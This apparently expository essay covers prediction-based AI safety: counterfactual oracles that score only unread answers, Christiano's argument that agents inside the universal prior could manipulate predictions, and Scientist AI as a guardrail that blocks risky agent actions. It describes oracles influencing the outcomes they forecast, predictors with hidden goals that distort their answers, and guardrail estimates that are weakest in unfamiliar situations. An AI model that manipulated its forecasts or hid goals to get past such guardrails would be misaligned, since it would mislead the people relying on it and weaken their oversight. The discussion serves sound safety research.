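Pretraining on existing text creates no incentive of this kind. Retraining on later text can reinforce a self-fulfilling forecast, but each round only fits the model to text that has already been written. Engineers could still create the incentive by deploying several forecasters and keeping the one with the best record, because that forecaster may have done well by influencing the outcomes it predicted.

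### Scoring only unread answers

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke proposed a way to remove this incentive from oracles, AIs that only answer questions, in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). Before anyone sees an answer, a random event determines whether it is hidden from people. If it is hidden, a machine later compares it with what happened and gives the oracle a score. If people read the answer, the oracle gets no score. The oracle therefore does best by forecasting what will happen if nobody reads its answer, and it cannot gain by influencing its readers.

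Suppose the chance of a run would be 0.08 without any forecast. The counterfactual oracle announces 0.08, the customers stay calm and the chance falls to 0.05. If the chance without a forecast were 0.6, the oracle would announce 0.6 and cause a panic. The oracle has no incentive to cause a run, but its forecast would still harm the bank. The forecast would also be inaccurate, because the chance of a run would no longer be 0.6 once customers had read it.

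Another drawback is that the method scores only unread answers, so if one answer in 100 stays unread, the oracle gets on average one score per 100 questions. The method works only for questions whose answers a machine can check without a person having seen them. It also requires that the oracle's objective cover only the current question, much like that of the boxed agent BoMAI. With several oracles, if one oracle's answer goes unread but people read another's, the second answer could bring about what the first predicted. Designers can prevent this by erasing all the answers together.

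### Agents inside the hypotheses

A predictor without goals may still give weight to hypotheses that contain agents with goals. In *What Does the Universal Prior Actually Look Like?* (2016), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that such agents could manipulate the predictions of Solomonoff induction. Some short programs simulate universes, and intelligent beings may evolve in some of them. These beings could work out that people elsewhere make important decisions with the universal prior. They could then make their universe's output match those people's data exactly, until a false prediction would serve the beings' ends.

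Such a program gets more weight than the true one if it is shorter. Suppose the true program needs 200 bits for the laws of our universe and 100 bits to locate the camera whose data we want to predict. The other program needs 150 bits for simpler laws and 20 bits for a place where its inhabitants can easily write output. The inhabitants also have to choose which data to imitate, which might take 60 bits if they consider only data that matter for important decisions. Their program is then 230 bits long and the true one is 300, so theirs has $2^{70}$ times as much weight.

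These numbers are invented, and different ones could reverse the result. If 20 bits were enough to locate the camera, the true program would need 220 bits and have about 1,000 times the rival's weight. The argument depends on whether the beings can find important data with fewer bits than a plain program needs to find the camera. Giving the predictor background information about our world would shorten the true program, but it might shorten the rival too.

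The usual error bound still holds, so if the true program is 300 bits long, Solomonoff induction makes at most 300 wrong guesses, whoever causes them. This bound doesn't make the system safe if one wrong guess at the right moment is enough to cause serious harm.

A better reply is that the beings need enormous amounts of computation, since they have to evolve and work out what our data look like before they produce output. The universal prior does not penalise programs for running longer, but any real predictor has to. The programs that Grau-Moya and colleagues ran stopped after a fixed number of steps, far too few for a civilisation to evolve. Christiano's argument is therefore a serious objection to Solomonoff induction with unlimited computation, but a weak one to existing networks. A network might contain a much smaller process that pursues a goal, but showing this would require a separate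 argument.

The predictor also might not be making a mistake. If the universal prior gives most of its weight to worlds where such beings control our data, anyone who accepts that prior should expect them to interfere. Someone who finds this absurd has a reason to choose a different prior.

### Scientist AI

Scientist AI is the most developed plan for using prediction as a safer alternative to agents. Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues presented it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), and Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero that year to develop it. The system is meant to explain the world without having goals. One part generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses these theories to answer questions with probabilities.

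Like AIXI, Scientist AI should average over theories instead of trusting the best one. If a theory with 10 per cent of the weight implies that a new chemical is deadly, Scientist AI should report a 10 per cent risk of death, even if the leading theory implies that the chemical is harmless. Bengio and colleagues want people to use it for research and as a guardrail that blocks an AI agent's action if the probability of harm is too high.

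Scientist AI is also meant to distinguish what is true from what people say. A language model learns to continue text, including lies and mistakes. Scientist AI should treat a sentence in its data as evidence that someone wrote it, and then estimate whether the sentence is true.

The most obvious objection is that anyone could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some goal and carrying out the answer. Bengio and colleagues recognise this danger. No property of the predictor can prevent it, so people would have to control who uses the system and how. A safer design also helps only if people choose it, and companies might prefer agents because agents can do more work without supervision.

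Research involves action, because someone has to choose which experiments to run. A system that chose experiments for the information they provided would behave like an information-seeking agent, and its goal would give it no reason to avoid side effects. People can avoid this by choosing the experiments themselves, but this loses some of the speed that makes automated research attractive.

Researchers also disagree about whether a system trained only to predict could have hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues argue that if the correct probabilities are the single best solution to the training objective, the system can't have a goal that distorts its answers. This is true of the exact solution, but a real system would only come close to it. Li and Teng show how much such a goal could still distort answers in rare situations when the average error is small.

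This matters most for the guardrail. Suppose it should block any action with more than a 1 per cent risk of harm. If its estimates are never more than 0.5 percentage points too low, it can stop every such action by blocking everything it estimates above 0.5 per cent, though it will also block some acceptable actions. If its estimates can be more than 1 point too low, it has to block everything to guarantee that it stops every such action.

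Suwandi derives a similar safety margin for Golden Handcuffs, a 2026 design by Ebtekar and Cohen for a pessimistic agent that hands control to a mentor when it expects to do badly. For a given training loss, the largest possible error after a particular history is inversely proportional to how often that history occurs in training. With an average excess loss of 0.001 bits, the excess after a history that occurs once in 10,000 cases can be as high as 10 bits. A guardrail's guarantee would therefore be weakest in unfamiliar situations, where people would most need it.
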